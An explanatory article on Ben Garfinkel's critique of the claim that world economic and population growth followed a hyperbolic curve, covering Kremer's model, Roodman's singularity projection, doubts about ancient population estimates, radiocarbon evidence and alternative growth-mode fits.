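# Ben Garfinkel's critique of the hyperbolic growth reading of economic history

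## The hypothesis Garfinkel questioned

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* is a long essay on premodern economic growth. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, posted it to the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 September 2020. He opens by asking whether the economic growth rate will stay roughly where it is, rise radically, or fall back toward zero over the next several centuries. Some economists, and a number of people who write about the long-term future, had argued that the growth rate has been rising for thousands of years along with the size of the world economy. If so, another large increase would not be unusual. Garfinkel examined how good the evidence for that pattern was.

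Garfinkel described the informal essay as part of "a hobby project that got out of hand" and shared it as a Google document because he did not expect to write anything more polished soon. The growth rate clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found very little to suggest that this rise continued a much older trend, and a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well. His view was mostly that we don't know which is right, since most of the premodern data is too unreliable to settle the matter. He concluded that there is less reason to expect a future explosion in growth than one might otherwise think.

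### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The disagreement is about how the growth rate depends on size. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, put the relation in a form that covers all the cases in dispute:

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy (or, in earlier work, of the population), s is a constant that sets the general pace, and B is the growth exponent, which measures how strongly growth rises with size.

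If B is 0, the growth rate is always s, whatever the economy's size. This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles in size. For values in between, the growth rate rises with size but less than proportionally. With B at 0.55, for example, a doubling of the economy takes growth from 3% a year to about 4.4%. Growth with any B above 0 is hyperbolic. Projected forward, the economy becomes infinitely large at a finite date, the "singularity" of Garfinkel's title.

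For example, if B = 1 and an economy is now growing at 3% a year, its first doubling takes about 17 years, because growth speeds up along the way. By then the growth rate is 6%, so the next doubling takes half as long. Each later doubling also takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into about 33 years.

The general result comes from solving the equation. If the economy starts at size y₀, its size after t years is

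y = (y₀^−B − sBt)^(−1/B)

and this goes to infinity when the expression in brackets falls to zero, at t = y₀^−B / (sB). Since the current growth rate is s × y₀^B, the waiting time simplifies to

time to infinity = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

For an economy now growing at 3% a year:

| Growth exponent B | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
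| 0 | 23 years | 23 years | 23 years | never |
| 0.55 | 19 years | 13 years | 9 years | about 61 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 8 years | 4 years | about 33 years |

The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes an economy that follows the curve exactly and never leaves it, and no real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. But it shows that the important distinction is between B = 0, which gives no singularity, and any positive B, which does. Lowering B from 1 to 0.55 delays the singularity by less than three decades, and even B = 0.1 would give a finite date, some 333 years off.

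### Kremer's argument

The best-known explanation of why an economy would grow faster because it is bigger comes from the economist Michael Kremer. His 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change* derived hyperbolic growth by combining an idea about invention with an old idea about population.

The idea about invention is that a discovery costs the same to make however many people go on to use it. One farmer's use of a better plough design leaves the design free for every other farmer. Kremer supposed that each person has the same small chance of inventing something, regardless of how many other people there are. Twice as many people then come up with twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Write A for the level of technology, p for population and g for the inventiveness of the average person:

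growth rate of A = g × p

Kremer held the supply of land constant and wrote total output as A × p^α, where A is the level of technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less output than the one before. Output per person is therefore A × p^(α−1), which rises as technology improves and falls as population grows.

The idea about population comes from Thomas Malthus. In a Malthusian economy, people who have more than they need to get by raise more surviving children, and the population grows until income per person is back near subsistence. Extra output turns into extra people. If c is the subsistence income, population settles where A × p^(α−1) = c, which means that

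p = (A / c)^(1/(1−α))

and hence that population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer offered one-third as a generous estimate of 1−α, which corresponds to the share of output that goes to the owners of land. On that figure a 1% improvement in technology ends up supporting about 3% more people.

Substituting the first equation into this result gives

growth rate of p = [g / (1−α)] × p

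The quantity in square brackets is a constant, so the population growth rate is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1. Because income per person stays at c, total output is c times population and follows the same path.

Both assumptions are needed. If technology improved at a fixed rate regardless of the number of people, a Malthusian population would grow exponentially. Animal populations that run short of food grow more slowly as their numbers rise, which is the opposite of Kremer's pattern. Humans differ in the model because a larger population finds more ways to feed itself.

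Kremer argued that ideas cross borders, even if slowly, so the relevant population is that of the whole area within which they spread. For most of the argument, that area is the world. This was his answer to the objection that populous countries are often poor and small ones often rich. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), but Belgians can use inventions from everywhere.

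Kremer then compared the prediction with estimates of world population that he had compiled from earlier authors, and which he acknowledged were subject to measurement error. In his table, the population is 4 million in 10,000 BC and growing at 0.0045% a year. By 1960 it is about 3 billion and growing at 2%. Population had risen roughly 750-fold and its growth rate roughly 450-fold, which is surprisingly close to proportional for so simple a model. After 1960 the relation fails, because population kept rising while its growth rate levelled off and then fell. Kremer accounted for this by extending the model so that people have fewer children once incomes are high.

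Garfinkel gave the name "Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis" to the general claim that the growth rate of total world output tended to rise in proportion to output, from at least the start of the Neolithic Revolution (the beginning of farming) until the 20th century. He regarded the hypothesis as fairly mainstream because Kremer's paper had about 2,000 citations and some textbooks on growth repeat its main claim. He was less sure how many economists accept the hypothesis.

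Taken strictly, "in proportion" means B = 1. In the comments under the post, Roodman objected that this was too narrow, because any B above 0 is enough for a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis. He had started by investigating B = 1 and never fully revised the document to focus on B > 0, so it switches between the two in ways he admitted could mislead readers.

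The hypothesis concerns total output, not output per person. One commenter wondered how growth could have been accelerating for millennia if living standards hardly moved before the Industrial Revolution. Both are possible in a Malthusian economy, where growth leads to more people at about the same standard of living. Roodman calculates gross world product (GWP, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year) for 10,000 BC by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each, which gives $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars.

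Garfinkel thought the growth rate of the world's total output rose from about 1600 and levelled off only around the middle of the 20th century. This is compatible with the steady growth of about 1.7% a year in the United States since 1820, because that figure measures output per person in one country.

### Why the claim mattered in 2020

Less than three months before Garfinkel's post, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on AI safety among other causes, published Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Roodman fitted a hyperbolic curve with random shocks to estimates of GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019. The fit gave B = 0.55, and the projected economy reached infinity at a median date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

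That is much sooner than the 61 years in the table above for the same B. An economy with B = 0.55 would already have to be growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019 to reach infinity 28 years later. The actual world economy, which doubled between 2000 and 2019, was growing at a little under 4%. Growth had already fallen behind the long-run curve, and Roodman noted that growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than his model would predict.

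Roodman did not believe in an infinite economy either. He took the result as a sign that the human economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and might surge or collapse. If the long-run pattern continued, he thought AI was the most plausible cause of the next surge.

In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues made an earlier extrapolation of this kind, projecting that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. As the date arrived, Gibbs (2026) reported in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the world had just over 8 billion people and that many countries were worried about low birth rates.

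The idea of a hyperbolic trend had a following among longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future and so care whether the coming century will be unusual. Garfinkel pointed to Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), a blog post by Scott Alexander, as a particularly clear summary of the hypothesis. Alexander argued that economic growth followed a hyperbolic path until about 1960 and then left it because population stopped growing hyperbolically. Extra output no longer led to more people, so it no longer led to more inventors. He suggested that AI might restore this link, since money could then buy researchers directly.

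Alexander credited most of the good ideas in the post to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano had written that, despite forty years of slowing growth, "the smart money is on acceleration eventually continuing". The idea kept its appeal after Garfinkel's critique. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued that an explosion in economic and scientific progress "would arguably be right on trend".

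These writers used the historical record to support forecasts that growth will rise to many times its present rate. If growth has been accelerating for ten thousand years, such a rise seems more like a return to normal, and the past century of steady growth in rich countries is what needs explaining. The same forecast sounds extravagant when compared only with that century, so it matters whether the longer acceleration really happened.

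### One continuing process or a phase change

Everyone in the debate agrees that growth is much faster now than in the Middle Ages. Garfinkel compared two accounts of how that happened, which he set out most plainly in an addendum to the post.

On the first account, which he called "stable dynamics", growth worked in basically the same way from the Neolithic Revolution to the 20th century. Growth rates rose, with many interruptions, most likely because a rising population produced more ideas. The Industrial Revolution would then be a continuation of this long acceleration and need no special explanation, except perhaps some luck in its timing.

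On the second account, the way growth worked changed around the Industrial Revolution. Some barrier fell, the economy passed a tipping point, or a new feedback loop began to operate, and growth went from slow to fast within a few centuries. Garfinkel called this a "phase transition" or "phase change". He conceded that this account is vaguer than the first, and it does not specify any one cause. He still leaned toward it, but largely for reasons other than the growth data, such as the views of economic historians.

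Roodman had made a somewhat different comparison, mostly between hyperbolic growth and growth at a constant rate throughout history. Constant growth is easy to reject because the rate has clearly risen. A single step up in the growth rate is a much stronger alternative because it also fits slow growth in antiquity and fast growth today, so those facts don't favor either account.

The two accounts differ over how growth changed before the Industrial Revolution. In Kremer's table, the world's population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 425 million in 1500. If the underlying growth rate was proportional to population, it should have risen about a hundredfold over that time. A phase change requires no such rise. To test the hypothesis, one therefore has to work out growth rates at dates such as 3000 BC and AD 500 from population estimates.

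## How reliable the estimates of ancient population and output are

Nobody measured the world's output before modern times, and few ancient states counted their people. An estimate of ancient GWP is therefore a guess at the population multiplied by a guess at output per person. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BC, for example, assumes a subsistence income of $400 per person.

For later dates Roodman relied on the economist Angus Maddison, who estimated average world income for AD 1, 1000, and 1500 onwards. For the years between AD 1, 1000, and 1500, Roodman assumed that income rises and falls with population. He acknowledged that this assumption can be wrong over short periods. For example, historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

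Another method takes the relationship between population growth and income in the 19th and early 20th centuries, when faster population growth went with higher income, and projects it back into antiquity. Roodman rejected this method because the world was already leaving the Malthusian economy in that period. Newberry preferred a series built this way in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, a review of the available datasets. The two methods disagree on whether people got richer in the first millennium. Maddison's average income falls from $467 to $453, while the projected average rises from $404 to $494.

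Almost all the estimated growth in ancient output comes from population growth. Maddison's average income in AD 1 is only 17% above $400, whereas the population in Kremer's table is by then 43 times what it was in 10,000 BC. The GWP series therefore can't be more reliable than the population estimates.

### Where the population figures come from

Most of the ancient population figures come from one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote historical atlases for general readers. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from the atlas, Roodman used it too, and Maddison drew on it heavily for the period before 1500.

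Kremer described the atlas's figures for dates before 200 BC as based on archaeological and anthropological evidence. Garfinkel tried to trace them and, as far as he could tell, everything in Kremer's table between 10,000 BC and 400 BC comes from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The population rises from 4 million to 100 million over those seven entries, and any pattern of growth within that period depends on that paragraph.

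McEvedy and Jones were open about how they worked. "We haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky," they wrote. "Well, not often." Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, collected many such admissions. McEvedy and Jones wrote that there are almost no data for Germany until the late Middle Ages, and nothing on which to base a calculation for the Maghreb before the 19th century, but their atlas gives earlier figures for both. For Burma they cited a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, but their series begins in 400 BC.

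Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, worked out from the text and the numbers how they filled such gaps. Sometimes they started from the first census and worked backwards, which is a sound method if one knows how many people were born, died and migrated in between, but for most places nobody knows this. They also assigned the same growth rate to countries they considered similar, or estimated how many people a certain kind of economy could support. Newberry found that their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC is based partly on the population density of gorillas today.

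The effects of these methods are visible in the atlas's figures. Between AD 1 and 1000, the population exactly doubles in 35% of the countries for which the atlas has figures. Afghanistan has half as many people as Iran at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800. Because copied errors all go in the same direction, they don't cancel out in the world total, as some errors would if each country's figure were a separate guess.

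Even where good records exist, the atlas can be far off. Its figures show the population of England and Wales growing by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700. A later reconstruction, which worked back from the 1841 census using estimates of births, deaths and migration, shows it shrinking by 0.07% a year.

Guinnane was mainly criticising economists who compare individual countries, and not all of his objections apply to world totals. He showed, for instance, that the atlas's rounding rules produce errors that vary with population size. But McEvedy and Jones rounded figures between 100 million and a billion to the nearest 5 million, so rounding can't change their world total of 170 million for AD 1 by more than about 1.5%. His objection about circular reasoning is more serious for world totals. McEvedy and Jones often inferred population from their view of the economy, and economists then used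 population to measure the economy. In an interview with the Long Now Foundation, Guinnane said that such an analysis only returns the assumption that went into it. In the version of his paper published in the *Journal of Economic History* (2023), he concludes that econometric results based on the atlas are unreliable.

Kremer had anticipated some of this and pointed out that random errors would work against his theory. If an estimate for some date is too low, growth from that date onwards looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly. He added that McEvedy and Jones seemed to think population rose after a big technological change and then levelled off, which is not his model. Although the early figures could be wrong by a large proportion, he had no doubt that early growth was tiny in absolute terms.

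The last point is surely right, but a phase change also implies slow growth in antiquity. Telling the two accounts apart therefore requires comparing two very slow rates, and proportional errors matter a great deal in that comparison. The argument about random errors holds only if the error at one date is independent of the error at the next, and McEvedy and Jones did not choose their figures independently. They defended their total for AD 1 partly by saying that, next to the accepted figure for AD 1000, it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they expected. In line with that expectation, their totals give growth of about 0.04% a year both in the ten thousand years before AD 1 and in the thousand years after it.

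Kremer also got similar results when he repeated his analysis with three other sets of estimates, but this is weaker support than it seems. According to Roodman, published world totals rarely differ by more than 30% where they overlap because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. Newberry called the quality of all long-run estimates "surprisingly poor", though his review is not fully independent either because it draws heavily on notes by Garfinkel and Roodman.

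### The figure for AD 1

Kremer argued that growth had already accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. On his figures, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. Both rates depend on his population figure for AD 1, which ends the first period and begins the second.

In the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano gave an example that shows how much. Suppose the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had been growing at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have grown over that time by a factor of

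5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

If world population rose fivefold after AD 1 and had grown at the same rate before then, the 170 million people of AD 1 would have grown from only about 13,000 in 10,000 BC. Nobody believes that, so growth must have been slower before AD 1. Kremer's table gives a smaller rise after AD 1, 3.6-fold, but leads to the same conclusion. At that rate, population would have grown 1,800-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1, but the table shows only 43-fold growth.

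Christiano then changed the assumptions. If the population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives

2^(10,000/1,500) ≈ 100

If population doubled between AD 1 and 1500 to reach Kremer's figure, it was about 213 million in AD 1. If it had grown 100-fold since 10,000 BC, it was roughly 2 million then. So little is known about that date that 2 million is hard to distinguish from 4 million, which leaves almost no case for acceleration.

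Part of the change comes from stopping in 1500 instead of 1700. This is fairer because Garfinkel agreed that the population grew a lot after 1500, and the dispute is about whether growth had been speeding up before then. The rest of the change comes from the AD 1 figure. The table below keeps Kremer's populations for 10,000 BC (4 million) and 1500 (425 million) and changes only the AD 1 figure.

| Population in AD 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1500 |
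|---|---|---|
| 43 million | 0.024% | 0.154% |
| 170 million (Kremer's table) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 213 million | 0.040% | 0.046% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 298 million | 0.043% | 0.024% |

If the true figure for AD 1 was 231 million, 36% above Kremer's, growth did not accelerate between the two periods. If it was higher still, growth slowed. The top and bottom rows are 75% below and above Kremer's figure, which is the margin of error for AD 1 in HYDE, a database of historical population and land use that itself draws on McEvedy and Jones. HYDE's compilers based the margin partly on their own judgement and advised treating it with care. Growth after AD 1 could have been anywhere from about half as fast as before to six times as fast within that margin.

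The figure for 10,000 BC matters much less than the one for AD 1. Doubling or halving it changes the average growth rate before AD 1 by only 0.007 percentage points, because the error is spread over ten thousand years. The same proportional error in the AD 1 figure changes the later rate by 0.046 percentage points, which is more than the entire earlier rate.

Christiano found it plausible that the AD 1 figure is off by a factor of two or more, and provisionally accepted that it can't be used to infer growth rates. He thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but did not count against it, leaving him close to what he would have believed without the data. The table partly supports this view, since the errors could also be hiding a stronger acceleration than Kremer found.

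Roodman ran a different check on his GWP series, raising all his figures together and then lowering them all, by amounts that increased with HYDE's margin of error. His estimate of the growth exponent B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date of the singularity moved by only three or four years. However, the series includes the growth since 1700, which nobody disputes, so a stable B over the whole series doesn't settle whether growth was already accelerating before then.

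### Genetic and radiocarbon evidence

Garfinkel also hoped that genetic studies might provide evidence that does not depend on the atlas. These studies use the variety of genes in people alive today to estimate how populations changed in the past. They measure "effective population size", which is roughly the number of breeding individuals in an idealised population that would produce the same genetic variety. For humans it is around 10,000. A commenter objected that this number can fall while the actual population is growing fast. If a farming tribe wipes out a distant tribe and spreads over its land, there may soon be more people than before, but much of the genetic variety is gone.

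Garfinkel replied that the commenter was most likely right, and that we probably can't learn much from the data about trends in total population. Genetic studies have also produced conflicting results on whether farming sped up population growth.

Radiocarbon dates looked more promising. Living things take in a little radioactive carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die, so researchers can estimate the age of bone or of charcoal from a hearth. Because more people leave more hearths and bones, the number of dated remains from each century can serve as a rough index of a region's population.

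In *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, Zahid, Robinson and Kelly built a population curve from 7,900 radiocarbon dates from Wyoming and Colorado. They first converted each laboratory measurement into a range of likely calendar years and added up the ranges. They then scaled up the earlier part of the curve, because older material is more likely to have rotted or washed away. Finally, they drew 1,000 artificial samples from a smoothly growing population to see which bumps could come from chance or from the conversion to calendar years, as several of the sharpest spikes probably did.

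Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the forager population of Wyoming and Colorado grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. Published estimates of the growth rate in Europe, where people were farming or taking up farming in the period covered, are about the same. Zahid and colleagues concluded that agriculture did not raise the long-term rate of population growth.

If Zahid and colleagues are right, growth was close to exponential for thousands of years while the population rose many times over, and B was near 0. That would count against both the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis and the idea that farming brought in a faster growth mode. They checked their growth rate against one from published estimates of world population, and the two agreed. The published estimates don't use counts of radiocarbon dates, so the check is independent in that sense. But they come from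 the group behind HYDE, whose early figures are largely educated guesses, so the agreement is not strong confirmation.

The papers Garfinkel read show less steady growth. In most of their graphs, a region's population rises sharply within a fairly short time, which the papers often attribute to the start of intensive farming there. In many of the graphs, it then stays flat or declines. Averaged over the few thousand years around a surge, growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for AD 1 to 1500, so growth in those later centuries may not have been unusual. This need not conflict with the steady long-run average that Zahid and colleagues found, since they also found shorter swings, with rates more than ten times the average.

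Garfinkel relied on published graphs and summary statistics. He found it too laborious to reconstruct the curves from the raw data, so he ran no statistical tests on them. He thought the best-grounded datasets were "at least weakly in tension" with the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, but gave about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon data are close to useless for choosing between the two accounts. He knew of several papers sceptical of radiocarbon data but had not looked deeply into the debate.

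Christiano trusted the method less and expected that, on closer study, he would not rely on it to track changes in growth, because people who change their way of life also change what they leave behind. When foragers settle down and farm, a rise in the number of dated remains may partly reflect more durable houses or more pottery.

Garfinkel also doubted the link to intensive farming. Many of the regions had farmed before the surge, and the papers did not explain why a new stage would have begun then. He suspected that the authors had defined intensive farming after the fact, placing its start wherever the curve began to climb, but conceded that he didn't know. Roodman called the radiocarbon material his favourite part of Garfinkel's document, since it suggested that farming, like industry, had brought distinct accelerations in different regions.

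Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel on the project, took on the statistical work that Garfinkel had left undone. Garfinkel told readers to expect it to largely supersede his own discussion of the archaeological data. In his master's thesis, Lintz tested Kremer's theory on radiocarbon data and found that larger populations did not reliably grow faster. Populations went through a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China after farming began, with no clear long-run pattern until the last few centuries. Lintz regards radiocarbon data as much better than the guesses Kremer used, but he acknowledges the thesis's weaknesses. He was ill for much of the writing, also had a part-time job, and rushed the last part. He believed that the main results would survive the corrections the thesis still needed.

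## Whether the growth record fits one curve or several

Even if the ancient population estimates were accurate, they might not show hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel tested this by fitting the growth equation to the estimates from 10,000 BC onwards, with population as the measure of size. He added later data points one at a time to see how the estimate of B changed. As he explained in the comments under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, B is not significantly above 0 until the data extend to about 1750. The data before then are compatible with growth at a constant rate. For the data up to 1700, the confidence interval for B runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

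That is a wide interval. Population rose about 150-fold between 10,000 BC and 1700, so with B = 1 the growth rate should also have risen 150-fold. With B = 0.5 it should have risen 12-fold, and with B = −0.2 it should have fallen by almost two-thirds. The regression therefore rules out Kremer's B = 1 but provides little evidence about smaller positive values, any of which would still lead to a singularity. Roodman's 0.55 is just outside the interval.

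The data points cover periods of very different lengths, so Garfinkel also tried weighting each one by its length. B was then significantly above 0, though still below 1, for most of the record. However, this result depends on a single data point, the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, which gets more than 40% of the weight because it covers 5,000 of the 11,700 years before 1700. When Garfinkel removed it, B was again not significantly above 0 until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

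The population series Roodman used, which comes mostly from the same atlas, shows why this point matters. The growth rates below are calculated from his figures, grouped into longer periods.

| Period | Population at start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 5000 BC | 4 million | 0.004% |
| 5000 to 1000 BC | 5 million | 0.058% |
| 1000 to 200 BC | 50 million | 0.137% |
| 200 BC to AD 500 | 150 million | 0.034% |
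| 500 to 1000 | 190 million | 0.067% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.100% |
| 1500 to 1700 | 438 million | 0.160% |
| 1700 to 1820 | 603 million | 0.456% |

Growth in the first period is less than a tenth of growth in the second. After that the rate rises and falls with no steady trend for several thousand years. It is higher between 1000 and 200 BC than in any of the next three periods.

It isn't clear that the first data point should be excluded, since a hyperbolic curve predicts very slow growth in a very small population. But the period roughly coincides with the first move to farming, so the jump in growth after it could also be a one-off change. The figures for both ends of the period come from the speculative paragraph behind Kremer's early data, so they are weak evidence either way.

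Garfinkel also compared how well an exponential and a hyperbola fit the data, again testing only the hyperbola with B = 1. The exponential fit better from 5000 BC until a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution. When the 10,000 BC figure was included, the two curves fit about equally badly.

Christiano thought that regressing on growth rates was a poor method because it is so sensitive to noise. He preferred to compare averages over very long periods, as in his AD 1 example. Garfinkel replied that one unusually fast period might be due to chance, and that a regression is the way to test whether the data reject constant growth. He added that the point hardly matters with data this bad, and that his regressions had not substantially changed his views.

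### Why the whole record gives a positive B

If the regression includes the last two centuries, B is clearly positive, and Kremer's estimate for the full record was close to 1. Garfinkel thought people had made too much of this. A record with a large, lasting rise in the growth rate will usually give a positive B, whether the rise was gradual or sudden.

Suppose that history consists of two exponential eras. In the first, a typical population is 300 million and growth is always 0.1% a year. In the second, a typical population is 3 billion and growth is always 1%. Fitting the equation to these two points, with population in millions, gives

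s × 300^B = 0.1 and s × 3,000^B = 1

Dividing the second by the first leaves 10^B = 10, so B is exactly 1. Yet growth never accelerates within either era. An economy that stayed in the second era would grow at 1% forever, but on the fitted curve it would become infinitely large within a century. The value of B also depends on the population sizes chosen. If the typical population in the second era were 30 billion, B would be 0.5.

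Garfinkel therefore thought that a test of Kremer's theory should rely almost entirely on data from before the Industrial Revolution, or even before 1500. He agreed that someone who only wants to extrapolate the trend has no reason to discard the modern data.

Roodman thought this was too harsh on Kremer, because a regression produces errors as well as a value of B. These errors, the gaps between the curve and the data, can show that the curve has the wrong shape. He pointed out that if the errors may follow any pattern, then every curve fits, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline. Standard methods assume that each error is independent of the one before, and a wrong curve usually breaks that assumption.

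In the two-era example, the fitted curve has growth rising with population within each era, while actual growth stays flat. Actual growth would therefore be above the curve early in each era and below it later. With many accurate data points, a test of the errors would detect this pattern. But the record has only a few dozen points, and the early ones are guesses, so a test could easily miss it. Kremer ran checks of this kind, and Garfinkel replied that he was criticizing Kremer's main regressions, not those checks.

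Roodman also asked what evidence could count against the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. The claim that growth "tended to be roughly proportional" to output does not describe the random variation around the trend, so nobody can calculate how improbable the data would be if the claim were true. Garfinkel accepted this criticism and admitted that he had never stated what would count as confirmation. He then proposed, as a minimum standard, that B should not be significantly below 0.5 given accurate data from 5000 BC to 1700 and a plausible treatment of noise. His own interval for B ends at about 0.5, so even his figures put the hypothesis close to the borderline. He had assumed normally distributed errors and acknowledged that Roodman's more careful method might give a different answer.

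### Roodman's model of random shocks

Kremer's regression adds a separate random error to the growth of each period. In a hyperbolic economy, though, shocks have lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population also slows later growth, because growth depends on size. An early run of good luck can bring the takeoff forward by centuries. Roodman built these effects into the equation, which he wrote informally as

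growth rate = s × y^B + δ + ε

The first term is the familiar one. The second, δ, is a constant gain or loss, such as the wearing out of capital or the loss of knowledge. The third, ε, is a random shock at every instant. Given the size of the economy at one date, the full model gives a probability for every possible size at any later date. Roodman chose the values of s, B, δ and the size of the shocks that made the recorded history most probable.

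He tested the method on simulated histories with a known B of 0.55. His estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.14 for a regression like Kremer's.

For his preferred fit, Roodman used 35 estimates of GWP between 10,000 BC and 2019. He gave the oldest about a third of the weight of the newest, and used only one figure per decade after 1950 because yearly figures might mix short-term ups and downs into the long-run trend. The fit gave the B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median singularity date of 2047. Under this fit, starting from 2019 output, the probability that the economy never reaches infinity is about 10^−69.

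That probability takes for granted that the equation is correct and will go on holding. It says nothing about the chance that the equation is wrong, which is far larger. The other results also depend on which data go in:

| Data used | B (standard error) | Median date of singularity |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.43 (0.04) | 2073 |
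| From 1 million BC, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 (0.04) | 2041 |
| From 1 million BC, yearly figures after 1950 | 0.52 (0.03) | 2060 |

B is far above 0 in every row, and Roodman's tests firmly reject exponential growth. But they reject only a single constant growth rate for the whole record, and they would reject that for the two-era example too.

The projected date of the singularity also changes with the data. When Roodman ended his series in 2000, the median was 2031. Adding the years to 2019 moved it to 2047, so the singularity became only three years closer over 19 years. When he replaced his GWP series up to 2000 with an older one by the economist Brad De Long, the median was 2022, which has already passed.

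Roodman then checked how well the model fits. If it were correct, each GWP figure would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the distribution predicted from the previous figure, and its percentile would not help predict the next one. Instead, the percentiles rise through 1820, 1870 and 1913, and fall from 1960 onwards. A test for independence rejects the model (p = 0.007). The same pattern appears when the model is fitted only to the data before each figure, with output surprisingly high in the first century of the Industrial Revolution and surprisingly low since 1960.

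No single miss by the model is very large. For example, when the model is fitted to data up to 1700, output in 1820 has a p-value of about 0.1, so a miss that large would happen about one time in ten if the model were correct. The runs of misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a phase change, in which growth would first outpace the old trend and then settle at a new rate. Roodman concluded that, at least within his model, the bursts of growth could not be treated as noise, and that accelerations "may be best seen as episodic".

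Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, concluded more narrowly that Roodman's model understates how much the dates could vary. The model treats successive doublings of the economy as independent, but he noted that a slow doubling is more likely to be followed by another slow one. He did not trust the model's probabilities for the singularity, and said that Roodman didn't either.

The model allows for wide variation. According to Garfinkel, when Roodman ran it many times from 10,000 BC, growth took off before AD 1 in about a quarter of the runs, which Garfinkel found very surprising. Because the model varies this much, a few slow or fast centuries in the ancient record would be only weak evidence against it, even if the figures were reliable.

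### Fits with separate growth modes

The best-known alternative to a single curve comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. His 1998 paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, revised in 2000, treats history as a series of growth modes, each with a constant doubling time. Hanson used De Long's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest ones, and extended the series back to 2 million BC, giving 54 data points.

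Hanson first modeled output as the sum of four exponential curves. The slowest-growing curve makes up nearly all of output early on, and the faster ones overtake it in turn. The average error was 1.8%, against 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But one of the four curves, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious stage of history and seemed only to smooth the transition from farming to industry.

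He therefore tried three modes with an adjustable transition between them. If x and y are the outputs of an old and a new mode, their combined output is

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to 0 makes it very gradual. The three modes fitted slightly better than the four curves, with an average error of 1.7%:

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
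|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change to farming, which implies a sharp transition, and at 0.09 for the change to industry, which implies a very slow one. He then used the modes to project when another might begin.

The industrial mode is the weak part of this fit. A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of more than 11% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson explained the gap by saying the world was still in the middle of a long transition. If so, growth should have been rising towards that rate, but the economy took 19 years to double after 2000. The recent slowdown is a problem for Hanson's curve as well as for Roodman's.

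A newer paper combines acceleration with a break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted separate regimes to world population, not output. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, took figures up to 1799 from HYDE, then from Gapminder, and from 1960 to 2023 from the World Bank. He found roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC and faster-than-exponential growth from then until about 1700. One equation covers both:

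growth rate = (1 / T) × (1 + N / N_B)

N is the population, T is 2,800 years and N_B is 390 million. While the population is far below 390 million, the second bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly constant. As the population approaches and passes that size, growth speeds up. Around 1693 the numbers in the equation have to change, and the speed of growth roughly quadruples. Yakovenko attributed this change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He calculated that without it there would be about 0.8 billion people today instead of 8 billion.

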